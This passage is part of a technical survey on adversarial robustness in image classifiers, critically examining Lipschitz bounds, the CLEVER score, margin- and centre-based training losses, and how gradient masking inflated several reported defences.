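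Averaging gradients causes a similar problem. Khromov and Singh note that the average gradient size over the training set can be far below the maximum, so it cannot support a claim about the Lipschitz constant. Dataset-wide figures can also hide differences between classes. Ngnawé and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 model whose logit margins were a poor guide to input margins, and found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably from class to class.

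### Why multiplying layer norms rarely helps

A valid bound on the Lipschitz constant would fix the argument. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. According to Luo and colleagues, even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently under a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The usual substitute is the product of the layer norms, which in deeper networks far exceeds AlexNet's 793,000.

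For ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that this product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest gradient they measured. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training.

The excess from layers that stretch in different directions compounds with depth. Luo and colleagues describe an estimate for ReLU networks that assumes these directions are random and independent. Under that assumption, each layer after the first makes the product too large by a factor of about π, or roughly 10²⁴ over 50 layers. In trained networks the directions are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

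Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, identify several other causes:

- **Inactive units.** Let *y* = ReLU(1000*x*) and *z* = ReLU(−1000*y*). Since *y* is never negative, *z* is always 0 and the true constant is 0. The product of the layer constants is a million.
- **Biases.** The constants added inside a layer determine where each unit is steep, but the product ignores them. Suppose ten ramps, each built from two ReLU units, all have a slope of 1. If they rise over the same interval, their sum has a slope of 10. If they rise one after another, the slope is 1. The product of the norms is 20 in both cases.
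- **Internal rescaling.** Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 changes nothing in the network's output. It can make the product 1,000 times as large.

Correcting for internal rescaling can lower the bound a little. For a three-layer MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues reduced it from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by searching for better scales. A more elaborate method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes. They also found that the product can be a useful bound for a specially designed network trained to keep it small.

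A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant also can't move the decision boundary. For the image that Brau and colleagues plotted, no valid l2 certificate for the ResNet-56 could be larger than about 0.07, however tight the bound.

### Local bounds and estimates

Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate needs a gradient bound only near the image. Some later methods compute such a bound for deeper networks by finding the range of values each unit can take within a small region. Luo and colleagues explain that a ReLU unit passes its input on unchanged if the input stays positive throughout the region, and outputs zero if it stays negative. Only the remaining units need a worst-case assumption. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) refines these ranges layer by layer as it calculates the bound. But the ranges widen as the region grows, and Kuang and colleagues caution that they become uninformative for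 large regions.

CLEVER avoids this calculation by sampling. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compute it for an image and one rival class as follows:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image and compute the gradient of the predicted class's lead at each point.
2. Keep the largest gradient size, and repeat the procedure for 500 batches.
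3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, to the 500 values. Its upper limit is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the lead at the image by this estimate. The score is the result or 5, whichever is smaller.

This requires computing 512,000 gradients per image and rival class, but it works on large ImageNet networks. The scores are often plausible. On all eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the untargeted tests, the average l2 score was below the average size of the perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack found. For one convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average score was 0.072 and the average perturbation size was 0.195.

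A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of a successful perturbation, and some of the scores did. When the target was the runner-up class, a simpler CIFAR-10 network had an average score of 0.599, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded with an average perturbation of only 0.262. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score was too high for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess there was fairly small, but those scores would still have been false as guarantees.

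Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, makes the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample adds a step to a fragile network that rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding function is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. A strict staircase is not Lipschitz, but it becomes Lipschitz if very steep ramps replace its jumps. If the ramps are narrow enough, a finite random sample will almost certainly miss them, just as it would miss a narrow notch.

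Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a white-box tool for people who know how their network works. Such users can compute gradients as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. With this correction, reducing ImageNet images from 8 bits per colour value to 3 did not inflate the scores of a 121-layer network. The average score for runner-up targets was 0.102 with the reduction and 0.142 without it. However, the correction requires knowing that the rounding step is there. Goodfellow's objection also covers gradients lost to numerical error, which a user may not notice and CLEVER does not warn about.

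## Training for larger probability gaps

If a network's Lipschitz constant stays the same, a wider gap between its top two probabilities gives a larger certified radius. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing cross-entropy with a probabilistically compact (PC) loss that widens this gap. The loss penalises a network whenever a wrong class comes too close to the correct one in probability. Training with it directly tests the cluster argument in probability space.

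### Where attacked images land

Li and colleagues start from the Lipschitz inequality, which limits how much a small perturbation can change the class probabilities. An attack succeeds when the probability of a wrong class exceeds that of the correct one, and this takes the smallest change for the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. They therefore conjectured that most successful attacks push an image into the class that was its runner-up before the attack.

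Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two attacks, FGSM and MIM. They raised the perturbation limit gradually and recorded the class predicted for each newly misclassified image. On CIFAR-10, most of these images moved to the runner-up, the second most probable class, at every limit, and CIFAR-100 showed a similar trend. As the FGSM perturbations grew, more images moved to the third, fourth or fifth most probable class. Li and colleagues suggest that FGSM's single large step can overshoot the runner-up. MIM takes many small steps, and its share of runner-up errors on CIFAR-10 stayed high.

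Other researchers found much the same pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-restrained Softmax Loss for the Model Robustness*, found it on MNIST for every digit except 1. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that a class's average logits predict which wrong classes a network will choose, for both ordinary and attacked images.

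These findings are a good reason to focus on the runner-up, but they don't show that a wider gap makes an attack harder. Li and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant exists but don't measure or limit it, so training could raise the constant as fast as it widens the gap.

### A required gap of 0.995

For *N* training images, the PC loss is

$$L_{PC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{k \ne y_i} \max\bigl(0,\ p_k(x_i) + \xi - p_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

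where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$ and ξ is the required probability gap. Li and colleagues set ξ to 0.995. If the correct class has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.2 and 0.1, the two penalties are 0.495 and 0.395. If the probabilities are 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, both penalties are zero.

An output that meets this requirement lies within 0.005 of its corner of the simplex, so the loss requires extremely tight clusters. Unlike cross-entropy, the loss is exactly zero once every gap reaches 0.995.

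The PC loss is slow to correct confident mistakes. Each wrong class *k* that violates the requirement contributes

$$-p_y\,(1 - p_y + p_k)$$

to the gradient for the correct class's logit. If the correct class has a probability of 0.01 and a wrong class has 0.98, that contribution is about −0.02. Cross-entropy would give −0.99. This may be why Li and colleagues used cross-entropy for the first half of training and switched to the PC loss for the second half.

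### The logit constraint

Li and colleagues added a second term to the loss because a gap must also be hard for a small perturbation to close. Let *m*(*x*) be the correct class's logit lead over the runner-up. A small perturbation of l2 size τ can lower this lead by at most about τ‖∇*m*‖, where ∇*m* is its gradient with respect to the pixels, so training should keep that gradient small. Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate supports this aim, since it depends on the same gradient.

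The derivation then replaces the gradient with a simpler quantity:

1. It approximates the gradient's size by the average drop in the lead over the worst perturbation δ of size τ, which is (*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* + δ))/τ.
2. It assumes that *m*(*x* + δ) is still positive, because a robust network would still classify the perturbed image correctly.
3. The drop is then smaller than *m*(*x*), so the gradient's size is below *m*(*x*)/τ.
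4. To keep the gradient small, training limits *m*(*x*).

The argument is circular because it assumes that the network already resists the attack. The condition that ‖∇*m*‖ is below *m*(*x*)/τ is equivalent to *m*(*x*)/‖∇*m*‖ being above τ, which means, to a first approximation, that the boundary is farther than τ from *x*. In a network that is not robust, this condition can fail, and then limiting the logit lead does not limit the gradient.

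In the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted, for example, the logit margin of 10.2 fell at an average slope of about 146, but with τ = 0.25 the derivation would put the slope below 41. Training could also satisfy a limit on the lead by scaling down all the logits, which would not move the boundary.

The two terms of the loss also work against each other, because a large probability gap requires a large logit lead, which the constraint penalizes. A gap of 0.995 requires a lead of ln(1.995/0.005), or about 6, in a two-class problem, and about 7.6 with ten classes if the nine wrong ones are equally unlikely. The constraint adds 0.05 times the lead to the loss of every image on which the correct class is ahead. The published formula also subtracts a constant threshold, which doesn't affect training when the weight of 0.05 is fixed.

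For one image in a two-class problem, the combined loss below the required gap is

$$0.995 - \tanh(m/2) + 0.05\,m$$

The training objective is lowest at a logit lead of about 3.6, where the probability gap is about 0.95. If training could set each image's logits freely, it would settle there, and the gap would never reach 0.995. The constraint can keep the logits from growing very large, but it doesn't control how steeply they change between nearby images.

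On test images, the measured gaps were far smaller than 0.995. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the average gap rose from 0.527 with cross-entropy to 0.558 with the new loss. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 0.131 to 0.231. If the Lipschitz constant stayed the same, these increases would raise the average certified radius by about 6% and 76%, respectively.

### Evening out the wrong classes

An earlier loss widens the same gap indirectly. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, train the network to spread the leftover probability evenly over the wrong classes. For each image, they compute each wrong class's share of that leftover probability and the entropy *H* of the shares, which is highest when all shares are equal. The loss for one image is

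$$-\,p_y^{\,\alpha}\ \frac{H}{\log(K-1)}$$

where *K* is the number of classes and α is 1/3 in their robustness tests. (Chen and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, but minimising it in that form would favour uneven shares, contrary to their stated aim.)

Suppose there are four classes and the correct one has a probability of 0.7. If one wrong class has the remaining 0.3, the entropy over the wrong classes and the loss are both 0, and the gap between the two highest probabilities is 0.4. If the three wrong classes have 0.1 each, the loss is about −0.89 and the gap is 0.6. The factor multiplying the entropy gives it little weight while the network still assigns the correct class a low probability.

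Chen and colleagues present clusters as part of the explanation. They plotted the CIFAR-10 classes using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions, and the classes looked more distinct after training with their method than with cross-entropy. Li and colleagues show similar plots for the PC loss. But t-SNE does not preserve distances, so the plots can't show how wide the gaps between clusters are.

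Wang and colleagues' distribution-restrained softmax loss instead adds to cross-entropy a penalty for the distance between the network's output and an even distribution (0.1 for each of ten classes). The penalty covers the correct class too, although they describe the aim as controlling the probabilities of the wrong classes. It therefore pulls every output away from its corner of the simplex and towards the centre. They report better accuracy under PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, but PGD was the only adversarial attack they tried.

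### The reported gains

Li and colleagues attacked their networks with white-box PGD, among other methods. The limits in the table are l-infinity limits on changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, so 0.04 is about ten brightness steps and 0.015 is about four. The figures are the percentages of test images that the networks still classified correctly.

| Dataset and network | Limit | Cross-entropy | Guided complement entropy | PC loss with logit constraint |
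|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 0.04 | 0.0 | not tested | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-13 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 9.1 | 52.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-13 | 0.015 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 |

The PC loss barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the VGG-13, a 13-layer convolutional network, scored 91.2% with it and 91.6% with cross-entropy. Across five attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the PC loss beat guided complement entropy in 22 of 26 comparisons.

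The gains depend heavily on the network. Under PGD attacks with the same limit on CIFAR-10, VGG-13 trained with the PC loss had 27.6% accuracy, but ResNet-56 had only 10.2%. The CIFAR-100 comparison also has a weak baseline. The cross-entropy network classified only 40.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 67.7% for the PC loss, but Chen and colleagues had reached about 68% with ordinary cross-entropy and a ResNet-56.

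The jump from 0.4% to 52.6% on CIFAR-100 is also hard to attribute to a wider gap. The average gap on that dataset grew by only 6% in the ResNet-56. The attack results come from a different network, so the comparison is rough, but something else must account for most of the increase. Either the new loss made the network much less sensitive to its input, or the attack stopped working properly.

When Chen and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-56 on PGD examples with ordinary cross-entropy, it kept 41.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at a perturbation limit of 0.04. Training with guided complement entropy instead raised this to 41.57%. On MNIST, at a limit of 0.3, accuracy rose from 83.67% to 83.85%. The t-SNE plot of the CIFAR-10 network again showed more distinct clusters with the new loss, although robustness had hardly changed.

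Li and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training. Under PGD at 0.04 on CIFAR-10, the combination had 33.7% accuracy, compared with 11.4% for cross-entropy with the same adversarial training. Their adversarial training was evidently much weaker than Chen and colleagues' version, with which cross-entropy reached 41.5%. Li and colleagues say they aimed to complement adversarial training, not to beat it.

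### How gradient masking misleads an attack

White-box attacks usually follow the gradient of a loss. If the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction, the search can stall even when an adversarial image is close by, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine uncertified defences that were accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

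A saturated softmax can cause it. With two classes and a logit lead of *m*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the lead has a size of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

This is about 0.12 for a lead of 2, 0.0025 for a lead of 6, and two billionths for a lead of 20. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient becomes exactly zero at a lead of about 104. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so the gradient's size doesn't affect them unless it is zero, which leaves them with no direction to move in.

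A lead of about 6, which the PC loss requires in the two-class case, is far too small to cause this. The PC loss can hide gradients in another way, because it is flat for any image that meets the required gap. An attacker who tries to raise the PC loss on such an image gets a gradient of zero. An attack on a network trained with the PC loss should therefore use a different loss, such as cross-entropy or the logit lead. Even then, the network's output may be so uneven that gradients at one point are a poor guide to how the output changes nearby.

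Researchers can look for masking in ordinary attack results. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists several warning signs, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turn them into a longer checklist. For a network without masking and an attack that works properly:

- Attacks with many steps should succeed more often than attacks with one step.
- White-box attacks should succeed more often than black-box attacks.
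- A higher limit should bring more successes, and a very high one should push accuracy down to the level of guessing.
- An attack without a size limit should eventually fool the network on every image.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial images where gradient-based attacks found none.
- Doubling the number of steps should not change the result.

Carlini and colleagues caution that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. But they write that there is "strong evidence for gradient masking" when white-box attacks do worse than gradient-free ones.

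### The PC loss and the checks

Several of Li and colleagues' results fail these checks. The table shows the accuracy of the networks trained with the PC loss under each attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Dataset and limit | Attack that should be stronger | Accuracy left | Attack that should be weaker | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 0.015 | White-box PGD | 52.6% | SPSA (gradient-free) | 22.1% |
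| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | White-box MIM | 32.4% | MIM transferred from a substitute network | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | White-box MIM | 32.4% | FGSM (one step) | 18.7% |
| SVHN, 0.2 | White-box MIM | 26.0% | MIM transferred from a substitute network | 16.2% |

The CIFAR-100 result is the most serious. SPSA, which could only estimate gradients from the network's outputs, fooled the network trained with the PC loss far more often than PGD, which had the exact gradients. White-box MIM also did badly, leaving 48.9% accuracy. PGD was the stronger attack on the other two networks. It left 0.4% accuracy with cross-entropy, compared with 3.9% for SPSA, and 9.1% with guided complement entropy, compared with 11.5%.

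So 52.6% cannot be the network's true robust accuracy. If both attacks used the same test images, the true figure is at most 22.1%. It may be much lower, since SPSA is usually weaker than a white-box attack that works properly.

The evidence on CIFAR-10 is less clear. White-box MIM evidently failed, because transferred examples and a single FGSM step both lowered accuracy more. Raising its limit from 0.04 to 0.2 only reduced accuracy from 34.3% to 32.4%. White-box PGD lowered accuracy more than the transferred attacks at a limit of 0.04, and at 0.2 it reduced accuracy to 7.5%, lower than any of the black-box attacks did. The published figure of 27.6% might therefore be close to the true value, but a stronger attack could well lower it.

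Many other comparisons give no cause for concern. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, accuracy was 39.7% under PGD with full access to the model, 85.6% under transferred PGD and 95.7% under SPSA. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 15.8% under PGD and 16.2% under SPSA.

The Carlini-Wagner attack normally has no limit on perturbation size, so any remaining accuracy is a sign that the search failed. After 100 steps on MNIST, accuracy was 78.0% with the PC loss and 42.2% with cross-entropy. After 1,000 steps on the same type of network, it was 30.1% and 0.0%. The 100-step attack was therefore too weak to measure robustness, even for an undefended network, and the 30.1% suggests that 1,000 steps were still too few for the PC loss.

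Li and colleagues argue that their method does not rely on gradient masking, and they give three reasons. Iterative attacks did better than FGSM, white-box attacks did better than black-box attacks, and larger limits increased the success rate until it was close to 100% at 0.3. The first two patterns hold for most of their results on the smaller datasets, except for the reversals on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their argument cites only these datasets, so it leaves out the SPSA result on CIFAR-100. The success rate at 0.3 was close to 100% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where accuracy under PGD was 4.6%, but not on MNIST, where accuracy was still 39.7%.

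They did not use AutoAttack, although Croce and Hein had released it earlier that year. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein tested both on 49 networks. The second version reduced accuracy below the figure in the original paper for 45 of them, while the cross-entropy version did so for only 21. This is a reason to distrust any defence tested only with cross-entropy attacks.

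No independent re-test of the PC loss seems to have been published. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues examined 13 other defences with a method that could also be applied to the PC loss. They keep a network's layers up to the features but train a new final layer with two outputs, which guarantees that at least one adversarial image exists within the perturbation limit. A good attack should find one, but for 11 of the 13 defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test.

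For one of these defences, the original attack found an adversarial image only 4% of the time because a programming error changed the network's behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to about 1%. A similar test would show whether PGD can find adversarial images in a network trained with the PC loss.

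### Very large logits and deliberately small ones

Defensive distillation is an older method that produced much larger logit gaps than the PC loss. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes training a first network with its logits divided by a temperature *T* before softmax, then training a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. After training, *T* is set back to 1, which makes the second network far more confident.

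At *T* = 100, this raised the average sum of the absolute values of an MNIST network's logits from 5.8 to 482. An existing attack that changes a small number of pixels then succeeded only 0.45% of the time. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by *T* again before computing gradients and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network and 86% against an ordinary one, so distillation had added no security against it.

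Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for small l2 perturbations, works on logits and avoids the vanishing gradients. It fooled distilled networks every time. On MNIST, distillation made the logits about 83 times as large but raised the average perturbation the attack needed by only about 25%, from 1.76 to 2.2.

Other methods shrink the logits. Label smoothing replaces the training target of 1 for the correct class with a lower number, such as 0.9, and divides the rest equally among the wrong classes. With ten classes, a network that matches these targets exactly gives the correct class a logit ln 81, or about 4.4, higher than each of the others. Logit squeezing adds a penalty for large logits. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) reported that either method, combined with Gaussian noise on the training images, often gave more robustness than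 adversarial training.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a network trained on one-step adversarial examples with label smoothing and larger random starting perturbations. The label smoothing masked the network's gradients, which partly explained its high measured robustness. According to Seguin and colleagues, several other studies also found that label smoothing hides gradients and protects against only a few attacks.

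Seguin and colleagues compared the logits of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks to measure robustness. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 94.5% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under attack. An adversarially trained one scored 74.0% and 41.5%. The adversarially trained network had smaller gaps between its top two logits, many close to zero and few above 5. Within that network, however, images with larger gaps were more likely to stay correctly classified under attack.

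Robust networks therefore have smaller logit gaps on average, but shrinking the gaps does not necessarily make a network robust. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks to copy a robust network's logits on unaltered images, and some of the robustness carried over. They then shuffled the logits of the less likely classes, or replaced them with their average, before training. These slight changes could weaken or remove the copied robustness. The pattern of logits among the wrong classes evidently matters, and losses that push all wrong classes towards equal probabilities tend to erase that pattern. Seguin and colleagues doubt that a simple penalty on logits can make a network robust.

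### Noise-robust losses on PathMNIST

Some losses are meant to limit the harm from wrong labels in the training data. In August 2026, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues tested whether such losses also protect against adversarial images in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*. They compared nine losses, including cross-entropy and a new one of their own, on small vision transformers. They attacked every network with FGSM, always using the gradient of cross-entropy, because a flat training loss could leave the attack without a useful gradient.

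On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, models trained with each of the losses failed badly at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that robust losses do not give adversarial robustness without adversarial training. FGSM is a weak attack, so its success is strong evidence against these losses on that dataset.

The networks did better under attack on MNIST and on DermaMNIST, a set of images of skin lesions. On MNIST, training with the new loss gave 80.63% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but that is about a tenth of the usual limit of 0.3. On DermaMNIST, a classifier that always gives the most common answer is right 66.88% of the time, and no perturbation can change its prediction. The best network scored only 73.32% on unaltered images, so high accuracy under attack on that dataset is weak evidence of robustness. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge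 that PGD would be a more rigorous test.

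## Training for class centres that lie far apart

The PC loss and its relatives compare probabilities, whereas another group of losses gives each class a centre in feature or logit space and trains the network to place the class's images near that centre and far from the others. The nearest-centre certificate has radius (*D*/2 − *r*)/*L*, where *D* is the distance between centres, *r* is the distance from the image to its own centre and *L* is the Lipschitz constant. These losses increase *D* or reduce *r*, but none of the four described here limits *L*.

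An early example is the centre loss, which Wen and colleagues introduced for face recognition in 2016. It penalises the squared distance between an image's features and a centre that follows the average of its class. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains that a network trained with this loss alone would shrink all features and centres to zero. The centre loss must therefore be combined with cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart. Later methods either push the centres apart or fix them before training.

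### Prototype conformity loss

In *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues extend a method they first published in 2019. They consider the set of all feature vectors that an attacker can reach by perturbing one image within the limit ε. They argue that the attacker can't find a successful perturbation if the sets for images of different classes don't overlap. A margin of more than 2λ between the closest images of different classes would prevent overlap, where λ is the largest distance from the centre of such a set to its edge.

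This is the Lipschitz argument in another form, because λ can be as large as *L*ε. The training pushes classes apart but does not measure λ, so nobody knows whether the margin is large enough.

The loss gives every class *j* a trainable centre $w_j$. For an image with features *f* and correct class *y*, it is

$$\|f - w_y\|^2 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\left(\|f - w_j\|^2 + \|w_y - w_j\|^2\right)$$

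where *K* is the number of classes. The first term pulls the features towards their own centre, the second pushes them away from the other centres, and the third pushes the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues add this loss to cross-entropy and apply it at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet.

In this form, the loss doesn't make clusters tight. The squared length of *f* cancels between the first two terms, so the loss is linear in *f* and has no minimum at the centre. For example, if two classes have their centres at 1 and −1 on a line, the loss for an image of the first class is −4*f* − 4. This is −8 at the centre and −24 at *f* = 5, so overshooting the centre lowers the loss. Multiplying the features and centres by 10 also lowers the loss at the centre, from −8 to −800, without moving the boundary of a nearest-centre classifier.

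On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 0.03, the network kept 27.2% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 0.01% for cross-entropy alone. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 90.80% to 90.45%. Applying the loss only at the last feature layer gave 13.6% under PGD, and applying it at the last two depths gave 20.7%. On CIFAR-100, the full method raised accuracy under PGD from 0.17% to 25.9%.

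Mustafa and colleagues also looked for gradient masking and found none of the usual signs. Iterative attacks were stronger than one-step attacks, white-box attacks were stronger than transferred ones, and accuracy fell as the allowed perturbation grew. An adaptive attack on the combined training loss lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.09%.

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on a publicly available network trained with this method. They list its originally reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 32.32%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.28% at a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031).

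### Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang and colleagues fix the centres before training. All centres have the same length, 10 in their main experiments, and point in directions that make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. With ten classes, any two centres are then about 14.9 apart. The loss is half the squared distance from an image's features *z* to the centre of its class:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|^2$$

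The class centres are fixed, so the features can't all collapse to one point, and training doesn't require cross-entropy. The network assigns a new image to the class with the nearest centre.

Pang and colleagues chose this loss partly because softmax discards some of the information in distances. If the logits are half the negative squared distances to centres of equal length, the squared length of *z* contributes equally to every logit and cancels in the softmax. This leaves only the inner product of *z* with each centre, as in an ordinary linear output layer.

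If two class centres are at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), features exactly on the first centre have a logit lead of 200. Features at (10, 50) have the same lead although they are 50 from the centre, and features at (30, 0) have a lead of 600. Minimising cross-entropy therefore pushes features outwards. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss for the same three points is 0, 1,250 and 200, so minimising it pulls features towards the centre.

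Pang and colleagues expected robustness for a different reason from the Lipschitz argument. Other researchers had found that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues reasoned that packing the features of a class closely together would give the network enough examples in each neighbourhood of feature space. But packing the features of unaltered images closely together doesn't limit how far a small change in pixels can move those features.

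On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer ResNet trained with the new loss kept 24.8% accuracy under an untargeted 50-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy and 4.3% for the centre loss. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 92.7%, almost the same as with cross-entropy. When the centres were placed randomly, accuracy under attack was still 18.4%, which Pang and colleagues took as evidence that both dense clusters and well-spaced centres help.

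Even in the original tests, networks trained with the new loss had a decision boundary close to most images. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average l2 perturbation of only 0.17 against them, compared with 0.07 against networks trained with cross-entropy and at least 0.63 against adversarially trained networks.

In 2020, two groups re-tested the method. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, first examined the logits. The largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200, as expected from the squared distance of about 222 between centres. With a gap this large, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is too small to represent in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%.

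Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and minimised the squared distance between the image's features and the centre of a wrong class. They targeted each wrong class in turn and counted the attack as successful if any target worked. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Croce and Hein tested a 110-layer version with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, and AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 0.00% at 8/255.

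The two accounts of the original evaluation conflict. Tramèr and colleagues say it relied on standard attacks that maximise cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues say they adapted their attacks to the new loss, and that their targeted version minimised the distance to a wrong centre. If so, it used the same objective as the attack that later succeeded. But it left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps, and it targeted only one wrong class per image, so an image it failed to turn into a "truck" might still have been misclassified as a "ship" if that had been the target.

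Another weakness of their adapted untargeted attack was that it maximised the distance from the correct centre, which doesn't necessarily bring the features closer to another one. In the example with centres at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), moving the features to (30, 0) raises the loss to 200 but leaves the class unchanged. Moving them to (−1, 0) changes the class but raises the loss to only 60.5, so an attack that maximises this loss perfectly would choose (30, 0) instead.

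### Gaussian clusters on a simplex

Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (*Beyond cross-entropy*, 2020) control the shape of each cluster as well as its position. Their Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss works on the network's outputs, one number per class, and the highest output determines the prediction. The target for class *i* is a Gaussian centred at 70 on axis *i* and at 0 on all others, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The centres are the corners of an enlarged probability simplex, and any two are about 99 apart.

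For each batch of training images, the method computes the mean *m* and the covariance matrix Σ of each class's outputs. With these targets, the loss for class *i* is

$$\|m - 70e_i\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \log|\Sigma| - K$$

where $e_i$ is the unit vector along axis *i*. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, up to a constant factor. The first term moves the class mean to its target, and the others bring the variance in every direction to 1. A variance of 4 in one direction costs about 1.61, and a variance of 0.25 costs about 0.64, so the loss also discourages clusters that are too tight.

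Ali and colleagues add a penalty on kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. The penalty discourages the outliers that a small average spread can hide, but it applies only to the training images, not to altered copies of them.

With ten classes, a typical output is about 3.2 from its centre, while the boundary between two centres is 49.5 away. The nearest-centre certificate would give a radius of about 46/*L*. Because the scale is arbitrary, the large numerator doesn't by itself imply a large radius. Ali and colleagues note that only the ratio of the centres' position to the spread matters, and they chose this ratio based on accuracy on unaltered MNIST images.

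They report that their method, without adversarial training, is more accurate under PGD and two targeted attacks than cross-entropy and three regularisation methods. The tests were mild, since PGD took only five steps and the largest perturbation on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 0.006 of the brightest pixel value, about a fifth of the usual limit of 8/255. All three attacks need gradients from the network, so the results lack the black-box comparison that might reveal gradient masking.

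The accuracy gain on unaltered images also depends on the baseline. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 82.97% with the new loss and 78.59% with cross-entropy, but Alfarra and colleagues reached 95.01% with an ordinary ResNet-18. A stronger type of network scored 96.19% with the new loss and 95.78% with cross-entropy. Neither of the two re-testing studies included this loss, so there is little evidence for judging it at the usual limits.

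### ClusTR

Alfarra and colleagues derived their training method, ClusTR, from the certified radius for a nearest-centre classifier. ClusTR optimises the distances in the formula for that radius, but not *L*.

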